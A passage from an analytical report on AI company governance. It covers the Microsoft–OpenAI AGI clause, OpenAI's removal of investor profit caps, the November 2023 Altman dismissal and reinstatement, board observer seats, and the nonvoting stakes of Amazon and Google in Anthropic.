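The clause can be read as protecting OpenAI's mission by keeping the most powerful technology away from an investor. The 2019 terms support this reading, since OpenAI took the definition of AGI from its Charter and gave the decision to the board of a nonprofit. According to The Decoder, the clause was originally meant to prevent a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. OpenAI also defended the clause in 2025, when giving it up might have secured Microsoft's consent sooner.

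On the other reading, the clause was a bargaining chip that OpenAI eventually traded for things it wanted more. The 2023 test fits this reading better, because investors' maximum profits have no obvious connection to whether a system is dangerous or whether one company should control it. The test mainly protected investors, since OpenAI could not use the clause to end Microsoft's exclusive rights until its AI could earn investors everything they were entitled to.

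The October 2025 agreement is the best evidence for choosing between the readings, because OpenAI had to decide which parts of the clause to keep. If its priority had been to keep AGI from Microsoft, it should have kept the exclusion of post-AGI models and made concessions on money. It did roughly the opposite, giving Microsoft access to post-AGI models under terms where a declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and revenue share.

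OpenAI kept some of the original protection in October, which weakens this conclusion. It would still protect its research methods and internal models after AGI, and these may matter more than the models it sells to the public. Microsoft's access to later models also required "appropriate safety guardrails", though the companies did not explain what those were or who would judge them.

The April amendment ended Microsoft's exclusive licence but guaranteed it access to the technology through 2032, whereas the 2019 clause would have denied it AGI altogether. A defender of OpenAI could also argue that, if the worry in 2019 was that one company would have sole control of AGI, ending exclusivity addresses it without anyone having to decide what AGI is. That argument is fair as far as Microsoft's market position is concerned.

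The evidence fits a change over time better than either reading alone. The clause began as a real but badly specified protection for the mission, and by 2025 OpenAI was using it mainly to bargain. OpenAI could trade it away because it was a term in a commercial contract, which the two parties can amend whenever both agree. The public was supposed to benefit from the clause but was not a party to the contract and had no right to refuse the change.

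The clause also gave both companies a financial reason to misjudge how advanced the technology was, since OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it. The Decoder notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the companies again made billions of dollars depend on it. An independent panel might have reduced this bias, but the companies dropped the arrangement before OpenAI made any declaration for a panel to assess.

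### Access to a model and authority over its developer

The clause controlled Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology but did not restrict OpenAI's own use of it. If the board had declared AGI in 2024, Microsoft might have lost access to the next model, but OpenAI could still have released it to the public. Any restraint on OpenAI would have had to come from its own board and managers, from the law, or from a separate arrangement such as a joint review of releases.

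Microsoft's licence lets it put OpenAI's models into its own products, so it can decide how those products use them. The licence does not give Microsoft authority over OpenAI, so Microsoft cannot use it to make OpenAI train a system, publish one or accept a particular safety test.

A licence can still affect safety by increasing the number of companies that make decisions about a model. Suppose OpenAI withdrew a model after discovering that it helped people carry out cyberattacks. The published terms do not settle whether Microsoft would have to withdraw it too. The "safety guardrails" in the October 2025 summary might cover this case, but they applied to models developed after AGI, and the April announcement does not repeat them.

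Contractual access also depends on cooperation. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's own AI development, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and selective sharing left his teams struggling to understand OpenAI's reasoning techniques. Microsoft's right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, which Nadella described at the trial, was a stronger tool. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft will be entitled to place one employee for every ten at OpenAI. These employees can learn how a system works and may notice a safety problem early, but the right to place them there does not let Microsoft overrule OpenAI's managers.

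Piedmont Exedra also describes Microsoft's approval right more broadly than GeekWire does, as a right to participate in "major decisions" that affected how it commercialised the technology. If the right extended that far, Microsoft may have had some say over how the technology was used as well as over structure. The 2019 memo lists only decisions about structure and money, so the broader description needs stronger support than one account of the testimony.

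Microsoft's clearest remaining influence on releases under the April 2026 terms is commercial. OpenAI must launch its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this means both conditions must hold before OpenAI can launch first on another cloud. If Azure were not ready for a new product but Microsoft intended to support it, OpenAI might have to wait. Microsoft could then affect the launch date for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

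## Working out what an investor can claim with and without a profit cap

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it removed the profit caps on Microsoft and its other investors, along with the nonprofit's right to profits above those caps. Removing the caps could cost the nonprofit trillions of dollars or leave it better off, depending on how valuable OpenAI becomes and how high the caps were.

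### How the cap worked

OpenAI (2019) capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after generating $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. TechCrunch also reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups.

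OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff, and the nonprofit would own the rest. Only directors with no financial stake in the business could vote on payouts.

An investor's payout under a cap is the smaller of two amounts:

Capped payout = the smaller of (investor's share × total value) and (multiple × sum invested)

Total value here means everything OpenAI eventually pays to the people and organisations with a claim on it. A market valuation is an estimate of that total, discounted for time and risk.

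Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 1 percent of the company, with returns capped at 100 times the investment. The investor can receive at most $100 billion. A 1 percent stake is worth that much when the company is worth $10 trillion, so the cap has no effect below that value.

**A $1 billion investment for 1 percent, with and without a 100-times cap**

| Total value | Payout with the cap | Payout without the cap | Excess that goes to the nonprofit |
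|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $10bn | $10bn | None |
| $10tn | $100bn | $100bn | None |
| $50tn | $100bn | $500bn | $400bn |

The table leaves out dilution. If new share issues cut the investor's stake to 0.5 percent, OpenAI would have to be worth $20 trillion before the cap made any difference.

The $10 trillion threshold also depends on the price the investor paid. Without dilution, a cap starts to bind when the total value equals the valuation at which the investor bought, multiplied by the cap multiple. The investor in the example bought at $100 billion, but one that bought at $2 billion with the same multiple would have reached its cap at $200 billion. New investors valued OpenAI above that in March 2025.

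### How high the later caps were

Most of OpenAI's money came in after the first round, so the well-known figure of 100 times is a poor guide to the caps on that later money. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was by then in single digits. The post also cites 2023 reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. Brad Smith's 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gives the same rate, which supports those reports.

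Accounts differ on Microsoft's own profit cap. In Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability puts it at 100 times Microsoft's initial investment, which would be $100 billion on the first $1 billion. Microsoft's early-2023 documents give a figure of $92 billion, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls a target and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* calls a projection. That figure may not be the cap, since a company can set a target well below its cap.

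Still, $92 billion was probably the cap in 2023, since Smith's memo and The Decoder's report both refer to a maximum. It is about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested, which fits Altman's remark about single digits. A multiple of 100 on the whole $13 billion would have let Microsoft collect $1.3 trillion.

Raising the cap by 20 percent a year would have weakened it considerably over time. A $92 billion cap would have grown to about $570 billion after ten increases and $1.4 trillion after fifteen. The nonprofit would therefore have received much less from profits made in the late 2030s than from the same profits a decade earlier.

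### What replaced the caps

Investors, employees and the OpenAI Foundation now hold the same kind of ordinary stock, and each share gains equally however valuable the company becomes. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that mark. OpenAI's description bases the payout on the price at expiry, so the Foundation would get nothing if the price passed the mark in 2035 but fell back below it by expiry.

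A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year. That rise would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. If OpenAI issues more shares, it will have to be worth more than that, because the test uses the share price.

OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers, but its tax filing gives some idea of the value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the filing valued the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. If the equity was still 26 percent of the company, the rights were worth another 5 percent.

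Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* cites a report by The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, because a payout that starts when the share price has risen tenfold and grows from there should be small when the price has only just reached that level. The Foundation may be entitled to buy the shares at a price far below that level, or The Information's source may have been imprecise.

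### What the nonprofit would receive under each set of terms

Under the old terms, the nonprofit had a direct stake of about 2 percent and a right to all profits above the caps, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which took the 2 percent from press reports of 2023. If all the caps bind at the same point, its payout is:

Old payout = the larger of (2% × total value) and (total value − the sum of all caps)

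Nobody outside OpenAI knows the sum of all the caps. The earliest investors' maximum was about $100 billion in 2023, and fifteen increases of 20 percent would bring it to about $1.5 trillion. Investors in the October 2024 and March 2025 rounds put in another $48 billion on terms that OpenAI has not published, and employees had caps of their own. The table therefore shows the old terms under two assumed totals for the caps, $1 trillion and $5 trillion.

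**The nonprofit's payout under the old and new terms (illustration)**

| Total value | Old terms, caps of $1tn | Old terms, caps of $5tn | New terms, 26% without the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5tn | $10bn | $10bn | $130bn |
| $1tn | $20bn | $20bn | $260bn |
| $5tn | $4tn | $100bn | $1.3tn |
| $10tn | $9tn | $5tn | $2.6tn |
| $50tn | $49tn | $45tn | $13tn |

The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is extraordinarily successful. With caps of $1 trillion, the old terms become more valuable once OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion. With caps of $5 trillion, that happens at about $6.8 trillion.

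The warrant would narrow the gap at very high values but is unlikely to close it. At $50 trillion, even the higher caps would have left the nonprofit with 90 percent of the total. To match that, the warrant would have to give the Foundation 64 percent of the company on top of its 26 percent.

Dilution changes these results. OpenAI's 2026 round cut the Foundation's stake to about 22 percent, so if the company were worth $10 trillion, the stake would now be worth $2.2 trillion instead of $2.6 trillion. Under the old terms, new investors would have reduced the nonprofit's payout by adding their own caps to the total that OpenAI had to pay first.

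The largest assumption is that OpenAI would be equally valuable under both structures. If investors would have refused to fund a capped company, OpenAI might never have reached the values in the lower rows of the table, and the nonprofit's right to the excess would have been worth little.

Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI lost $41.55 billion in 2025 from changes in the value of convertible interests and a warrant liability. This loss does not measure the value the nonprofit gave up, which was the profits above the caps that it might have received decades later. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* quotes the Financial Times describing the same accounting effect, which inflated Anthropic's reported loss.

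### The case that the nonprofit gave up too much

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI's nonprofit held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and exchanged them for a minority stake and a warrant with vague terms. He estimates in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than 50 percent of the shares. He values control of the business at 20 to 40 percent, before counting any profits above the caps.

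Obsolete illustrates the possible loss using economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to the world. On his assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion, and the Foundation's 26 percent would be worth $8 trillion. Under the old terms, with caps of $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $25.9 trillion.

Such a valuation is extremely speculative, but the critics' argument does not depend on it being likely. If OpenAI ends up worth either $30.9 trillion or $1 trillion, the new terms cost the nonprofit about $18 trillion in the first case and give it an extra $240 billion in the second. The nonprofit then loses on average if the chance of the higher value is more than about 1.3 percent. A valuable warrant would raise that threshold, as would any doubt about how useful the extra trillions would be to a charity in a world transformed by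 AGI.

Critics also doubt that anyone bargained hard for the nonprofit. OpenAI points out that the nonprofit's board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. But Not For Private Gain notes that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the new company's board. Those directors have duties to both the charity that is giving up the profits and the business whose shareholders are gaining them.

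The nonprofit's terms improved during 2025. In January, press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as 9 to 19 percent of the company. In September, Taylor promised more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, and the final stake was worth $130 billion. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation. Not For Private Gain still concludes that the financial terms are a loss for the public unless the warrant is far more generous than it expects.

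### The replies

Altman defended removing the profit caps in May 2025 by arguing that the market had changed. In a statement that Obsolete quotes, he wrote that the caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". With many strong AI companies, competition should keep any one of them from earning the enormous profits that the caps were meant to divide. If investors' returns would rarely reach the caps, the nonprofit lost little by giving them up.

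Obsolete replies that investors would then have had little reason to want the profit caps removed. But investors had other reasons to want a new structure, because they disliked the old one's complexity and wanted shares they could eventually sell on a stock market. OpenAI could perhaps have satisfied them with simpler terms that still limited their returns, but there is no public sign that it offered any.

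Microsoft's figures are better evidence against the claim that the caps would rarely bind. If its cap was $92 billion and rose by 20 percent in 2025, it stood at about $110 billion when Microsoft received stock worth $135 billion. By the autumn of 2026, when Microsoft's stake was worth nearly $290 billion, the cap would have been about $132 billion. The comparison is imperfect because a share price reflects profits expected many years ahead, when the cap would have been higher. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's largest investor could have reached its cap before OpenAI was worth $10 trillion. Altman's argument is more persuasive for a cap of 100 times a recent valuation than for Microsoft's cap of about seven times.

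OpenAI's other financial argument is that uncapped shares help it raise money, and that the nonprofit benefits from what the money builds. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor writes that the Foundation's equity will be worth more as the company succeeds. The Foundation's stake has been diluted but has so far gained value, roughly doubling in a year to about $275 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation of autumn 2026.

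Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, disputes that the caps held back OpenAI's fundraising. Obsolete quotes him as saying that a limit of 100 times the capital invested "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". He is probably right about that multiple, since few investors would turn down a chance to make 100 times their money. But investors who faced single-digit caps had a much stronger objection, and OpenAI's later backers made their funding conditional on a restructuring.

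Even if uncapped shares helped OpenAI grow, it would have to grow much more to make up for the profits the nonprofit would lose in the best outcomes. A capped OpenAI worth $10 trillion, with caps of $5 trillion, would have paid the nonprofit $5 trillion. An uncapped OpenAI would have to be worth $19 trillion for a 26 percent stake to match that. The fundraising argument is much stronger if the realistic alternative was a capped company worth $1 trillion, because the Foundation would then be better off with 26 percent of a company worth only $80 billion.

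Defenders also point out that the Foundation kept control. California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) makes this a term of the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general reviewed whether the nonprofit would keep control and whether it was being treated fairly, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. She then announced that she had no objection, in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

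Keeping control does not compensate the nonprofit for the lost profits, because it already had both. It does make the restructuring less harmful to the mission than the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control as well. How much control protects the mission depends on whether the directors would use their power. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but it backed down within days, which gives Weissman's criticism some support.

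### How removing a cap changes incentives

An investor that has reached its profit cap gains nothing if the company becomes more valuable. An uncapped investor keeps gaining, so it has more reason to favour a gamble that could produce an enormous profit.

The investor with 1 percent of OpenAI can claim at most $100 billion. Suppose the company can either follow a careful plan that makes it worth $10 trillion or take a gamble with a 30 percent chance of making it worth $50 trillion and a 70 percent chance of making it worthless.

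**What the investor receives from each plan**

| Investor's terms | Careful plan | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% with a cap of $100bn | $100bn | $30bn |
| 1% without a cap | $100bn | $150bn |

The capped investor should prefer the careful plan, and the uncapped investor should prefer the gamble. The cap discourages gambling only when the company is near or above the $10 trillion threshold. If both possible outcomes were far below it, the two investors would receive the same amounts.

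The caps transferred the reward for an extreme outcome from investors to the nonprofit. Once OpenAI had paid all the caps, the nonprofit would have received every further dollar. As the Foundation, it now receives about 22 cents of each further dollar, plus whatever the warrant adds. The old nonprofit therefore had a stronger financial reason to want an extreme outcome than the Foundation has today. To stop the directors from pursuing such an outcome recklessly, OpenAI relied on their legal duty to the mission and on a rule barring directors with a financial stake from voting on conflicts.

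Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. The concern is reasonable because the warrant has a deadline. If OpenAI's share price is just below the tenfold mark in 2039, delaying a profitable model for another year of testing could cost the Foundation a very large sum. The old claim on excess profits had no fixed deadline, although caps that rose each year would also have rewarded earlier profits.

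When OpenAI exchanged an investor's capped claim for ordinary stock, the investor gained a larger possible payout but no right to order a training run, approve a release or see a safety test. The investor may now have more incentive to push OpenAI to move faster, but it still has to persuade someone who can make that decision.

Unlike its outside investors, some of OpenAI's employees train models and decide when they are ready. Employees also now hold shares without a profit cap, so the change in incentives may affect the use of OpenAI's systems more directly through staff than through outside investors. Altman has more influence over those decisions than almost anyone, but according to Transformer, he was not taking any equity in the new company.

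The two attorneys general also limited how far financial interests could affect safety decisions. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security matters. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. An uncapped investor could lose far more from such a decision than a capped one, but its shares do not entitle it to overrule the committee.

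## Checking what an investor without a board vote can do

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no vote when the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 or when they reinstated him five days later. The directors did not consult Microsoft before dismissing him. The crisis is therefore a good test of what an investor can do without a vote.

Emails, text messages and testimony from Musk's lawsuit have since added a lot to the early press accounts, but the record is still incomplete. GeekWire points out that the exhibits filed before the trial were selected to support Musk's case. The jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so its verdict doesn't settle who or what brought Altman back.

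### Microsoft's position before the crisis

By then Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI in three investments. A judge's January 2026 ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, lists the most Microsoft could receive on each: $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion. The $92 billion total confirms that the figure in Microsoft's 2023 board memo was its profit cap. Microsoft therefore had far more to lose than the money it had put in.

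Its veto over "Major Decisions" did not help, because the reported list of those decisions does not include choosing the chief executive. Confino (2023) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the board didn't need anyone's permission.

Microsoft controlled the cloud computing that OpenAI needed every day. Under their 2019 agreement, it was the exclusive supplier to both the nonprofit and the for-profit arm. It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI researchers who moved to Microsoft could therefore expect to find the computers they were used to and much of their earlier work.

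### From Altman's dismissal to his return

Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On the evening of Thursday 16 November they told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, about the decision. They had chosen her as interim chief executive. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon.

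In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." By that night Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had resigned, along with the head of research and several other researchers.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft was ready to set up an alternative employer for OpenAI's staff. Nadella sent Altman a message in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* reports that Microsoft had established the subsidiary by Saturday morning, but Smith's message shows that the papers were still unfiled that evening. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and the shares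 they had not yet earned.

On Saturday, Fortune (2023) reported that other investors were also pressing for Altman's return. The directors seemed open to it. In messages published in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, Altman wrote on Sunday that the board had said all weekend that it wanted him back. That morning D'Angelo asked for time until the end of the day. Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had refused and that they needed to start preparing a "plan b".

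The talks failed that evening. Murati told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night. She brought Nadella into the discussions and wrote that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". He couldn't, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Nadella then announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Some early reports treated the hiring as complete. On Monday, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". But the messages show that Altman was still trying to return to OpenAI. Shortly before midnight on Sunday, he told Murati that their plan was the best chance "to get company back and keep people". If it failed, he wrote, they would have "a new thing and the compute and the ip", presumably meaning the Microsoft subsidiary.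 He also suggested a petition in which everyone would threaten to quit and join it.

Microsoft widened its offer to all OpenAI employees, and hundreds of them signed a letter saying they would accept it unless the board reversed its decision. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Early on Monday Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", according to The Verge Today. Scott's reply, "For real this time?", suggests that he had heard this before. OpenAI did not announce Altman's return and a new board until late on Tuesday.

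### Why the directors gave way

Direct pressure from investors was not enough to sway the directors. By Sunday evening they had faced two days of it and had heard Nadella's views from him directly, but they still appointed Shear. The situation changed when Microsoft made its job offer public and the staff threatened to accept it.

The offer made the employees' threat to quit more credible. An employee who resigned on Friday gave up unvested shares and had to look for work alone. By Monday, the same person could expect to move with hundreds of colleagues to an employer that had budgeted to replace those shares. Microsoft could therefore put pressure on the board without withholding any of its own money, because its offer left employees with much less to lose by quitting.

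Microsoft's threat to hire the team was also believable, even though the $25 billion cost was nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor, so he had a good reason to pay if the board held out.

It is much harder to show that Microsoft used computing as a threat. Microsoft could have slowed OpenAI's work by withholding servers or any promised computing credits it had not yet provided, but GeekWire's detailed account of the court documents includes no such threat. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he was trying to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. Cutting off OpenAI would have put those services at risk. Computing still strengthened the job offer, because researchers would have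 had less reason to join an employer that couldn't supply it.

The employees also had a financial motive. Besides the shares they had not yet earned, they expected to sell some they already owned in a sale led by Thrive Capital, and buyers might have withdrawn if OpenAI fell apart. We can't tell from this how many employees acted on that motive, and money cannot fully explain why they demanded Altman's return. If they trusted Microsoft to match their shares, they could have left without demanding anything. But they may have doubted the offer, or expected OpenAI's shares to grow faster than anything Microsoft would give them.

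The best evidence of loyalty is that Brockman and some researchers left on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anything. They accepted a real loss, though people with their reputations could easily find other work. In an email that weekend, Scott described a "whole horde" of employees who had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign." That is weaker evidence, because the employees had not yet resigned and Scott was reporting it second-hand.

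Sutskever and Murati made the two most important changes of side, and loyalty does not explain either, because both had complained about Altman before his dismissal. Sutskever had written a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that he reversed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary". Murati's complaints had contributed to the dismissal, but Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports that Murati criticised Altman's honesty in her own testimony and said she had feared the company would break apart.

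The board made its position worse by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors who would not describe what he had done. But a fuller explanation might not have saved the decision. Murati wrote on Sunday that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues" with Altman, yet she kept working for his return. Sutskever had compiled many of the reasons himself. Both came to see losing the staff as the greater danger.

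The threat of mass departure was therefore probably the immediate cause of the reversal, and Microsoft's offer made that threat much stronger. But Microsoft may not have been essential. Murati also worried that researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI, and her plan to keep them together included rallying them around Microsoft and the software company Salesforce. Without Microsoft, OpenAI might still have lost many of the same people, but to several employers. The directors might then have found it easier to hold out, because the staff would have been negotiating separately and some would have stayed.

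### How far Microsoft chose the new board

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith what they thought of possible new directors. GeekWire first reported these messages with the names blacked out and described Microsoft's role as "something closer to a shadow veto". GeekWire later obtained the names, which make it possible to check that description.

**Microsoft's views on candidates for OpenAI's board**

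| Candidate | Microsoft's view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella and Scott objected | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith called him "too risky" | Joined at once |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined later |

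Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined, but OpenAI may have had its own reasons for passing over them. Summers's case is more informative because he joined despite Smith's concern. D'Angelo, one of the four who had dismissed Altman, also kept his seat. Microsoft had a special chance to object, and Altman took its objections seriously enough to ask whether it could "live with" the final list. But it could not block a candidate whom Altman and the outgoing directors both accepted.

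In Nadella's account, Altman started the discussion and the board was free to ignore his suggestions. The board did have that legal right, but this understates Microsoft's influence. Altman was negotiating with the board at the time, and Microsoft had promised him a job if the talks failed, so he would have been unwise to choose directors Microsoft could not accept. Microsoft had this influence only as long as Altman needed the job offer as an alternative.

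Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up." His answer suggests he was looking for stability, and gives no sign that he wanted directors who would release models faster. However, a board chosen for stability may be less willing to confront a chief executive over safety.

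In *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Meyer (2023) judged on 22 November that Microsoft had done very well. Toner and McCauley had left OpenAI's board and Altman was back, but Microsoft had gained no vote. A week later, in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, Meyer (2023) relayed a report that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would have a seat on the enlarged board.

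### What a board observer gets

Microsoft got an observer seat, which let it attend board meetings and read the board's papers but not vote. An observer's exact rights depend on its contract with the company. Boards settle many questions by discussion, without a close vote, so an observer who is allowed to speak and argues well can sometimes affect the result as much as a director.

The company normally keeps the right to exclude the observer from part of a meeting. Boards often do this when they take legal advice, since sharing the advice with an outsider can end the privilege that keeps it confidential in court. They may also ask the observer to leave when the discussion concerns a deal with the observer's employer or plans to compete with it. Those two grounds could have kept Microsoft's observer out of discussions about the cloud contract, the technology licence and many of OpenAI's products.

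Observers usually promise to keep what they learn confidential. Such a promise might allow Microsoft's representative to warn Microsoft's senior executives that OpenAI was short of cash, but not to share OpenAI's launch plans with its own product teams. But an observer generally doesn't owe the company a director's duty of loyalty, and can argue openly for the investor's interests.

An observer seat would probably not have warned Microsoft about Altman's dismissal. The other four directors kept their plan from Altman and Brockman, who were both on the board, and could also have kept an observer out of the discussion. The seat is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a growing dispute between the board and the chief executive, which an attentive observer might notice over several meetings.

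### The observer seats Microsoft and Apple gave up

Nadella asked for changes soon after the dismissal. On 20 November he said, "Surprises are bad," but left it unclear whether Microsoft wanted its own directors (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Microsoft then pushed for the observer seat and received it before the end of 2023 (Axios, 2024, *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*).

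Microsoft gave up the seat about eight months after the crisis. On 9 July 2024 its deputy general counsel, Keith Dolliver, wrote to OpenAI that Microsoft was resigning with immediate effect. He praised "significant progress" at OpenAI, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board* (2024) quotes him as writing, "we no longer believe our limited role as an observer is necessary." Press reports linked the decision to regulators' interest in the partnership. Both reasons could be true, since Microsoft would have had less reason to defend a seat that had become less useful.

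Apple dropped its plan to take an observer role at about the same time, according to Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024). Apple had agreed to build ChatGPT into its devices but had not invested in OpenAI. The plan shows that a company can offer an observer seat to secure a commercial relationship, so the seat alone is poor evidence of an investor's power.

Microsoft lost little leverage when it gave up its nonvoting seat on OpenAI's board. The seat had made it easier to learn about decisions, but Nadella and Altman could still contact each other directly, and Microsoft kept its veto over major decisions. A year later, with no one in the boardroom, it used that veto to negotiate over OpenAI's restructuring.

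### A checklist for investors without votes

The crisis suggests four things to check when an investor has no vote but may still be able to change a board's decision.

1. **Can it make a credible offer to the staff?** The investor needs money, suitable work for them and a willingness to hire them all. Microsoft had these in 2023, but a repeat would cost far more. By May 2026 Brockman's stake in OpenAI alone was worth $30 billion, according to NDTV, which is more than Microsoft had budgeted for the whole team. A purely financial investor such as a sovereign fund would also struggle to offer researchers a place to continue their work.

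2. **Does it control something the company can't quickly replace?** Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in 2023. OpenAI has since signed contracts with several others, so Microsoft could do less damage by withholding computing, and a group of departing employees could find it elsewhere. For any other supplier, the question is how long the company could operate without it.

3. **Does it learn about decisions in time, and from whom?** Microsoft had almost no warning of the dismissal, but once the crisis began it received frequent messages from Altman and Murati. Those contacts were more useful than formal information rights would have been, because they described the board's position hour by hour. They were also partisan. An investor that relies on managers for information may hear only their side of a dispute with the board.

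4. **Can it act before the company settles on another course?** Microsoft had papers for a new subsidiary ready within 33 hours of the dismissal, before the board had found a lasting replacement for Altman. Had it needed weeks, Shear might have persuaded enough people to stay, or they might have scattered to other companies. An investor that needs approval from regulators or its own shareholders before it can act will often be too late.

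## Checking what nonvoting investors in Anthropic can do

Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic and major suppliers to it, but they cannot vote for its directors. Microsoft's position at OpenAI is similar, except that Microsoft could veto OpenAI's restructuring. No comparable veto at Anthropic has become public, so the formal powers of Amazon and Google depend mainly on the class of stock they own.

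### What Amazon and Google own

Amazon and Google both hold nonvoting Class N shares in Anthropic. After the company's listing in November 2026, Amazon owned about 1.92 billion shares (14.7 percent) and Google about 1.77 billion (13.7 percent), according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion and Google's about $147 billion.

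These percentages count only shares that Anthropic has issued. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on that basis, and about $1.5 trillion with stock options, restricted stock and similar securities included. Counting those securities too, Amazon's stake is about 11 percent and Google's is about 10 percent.

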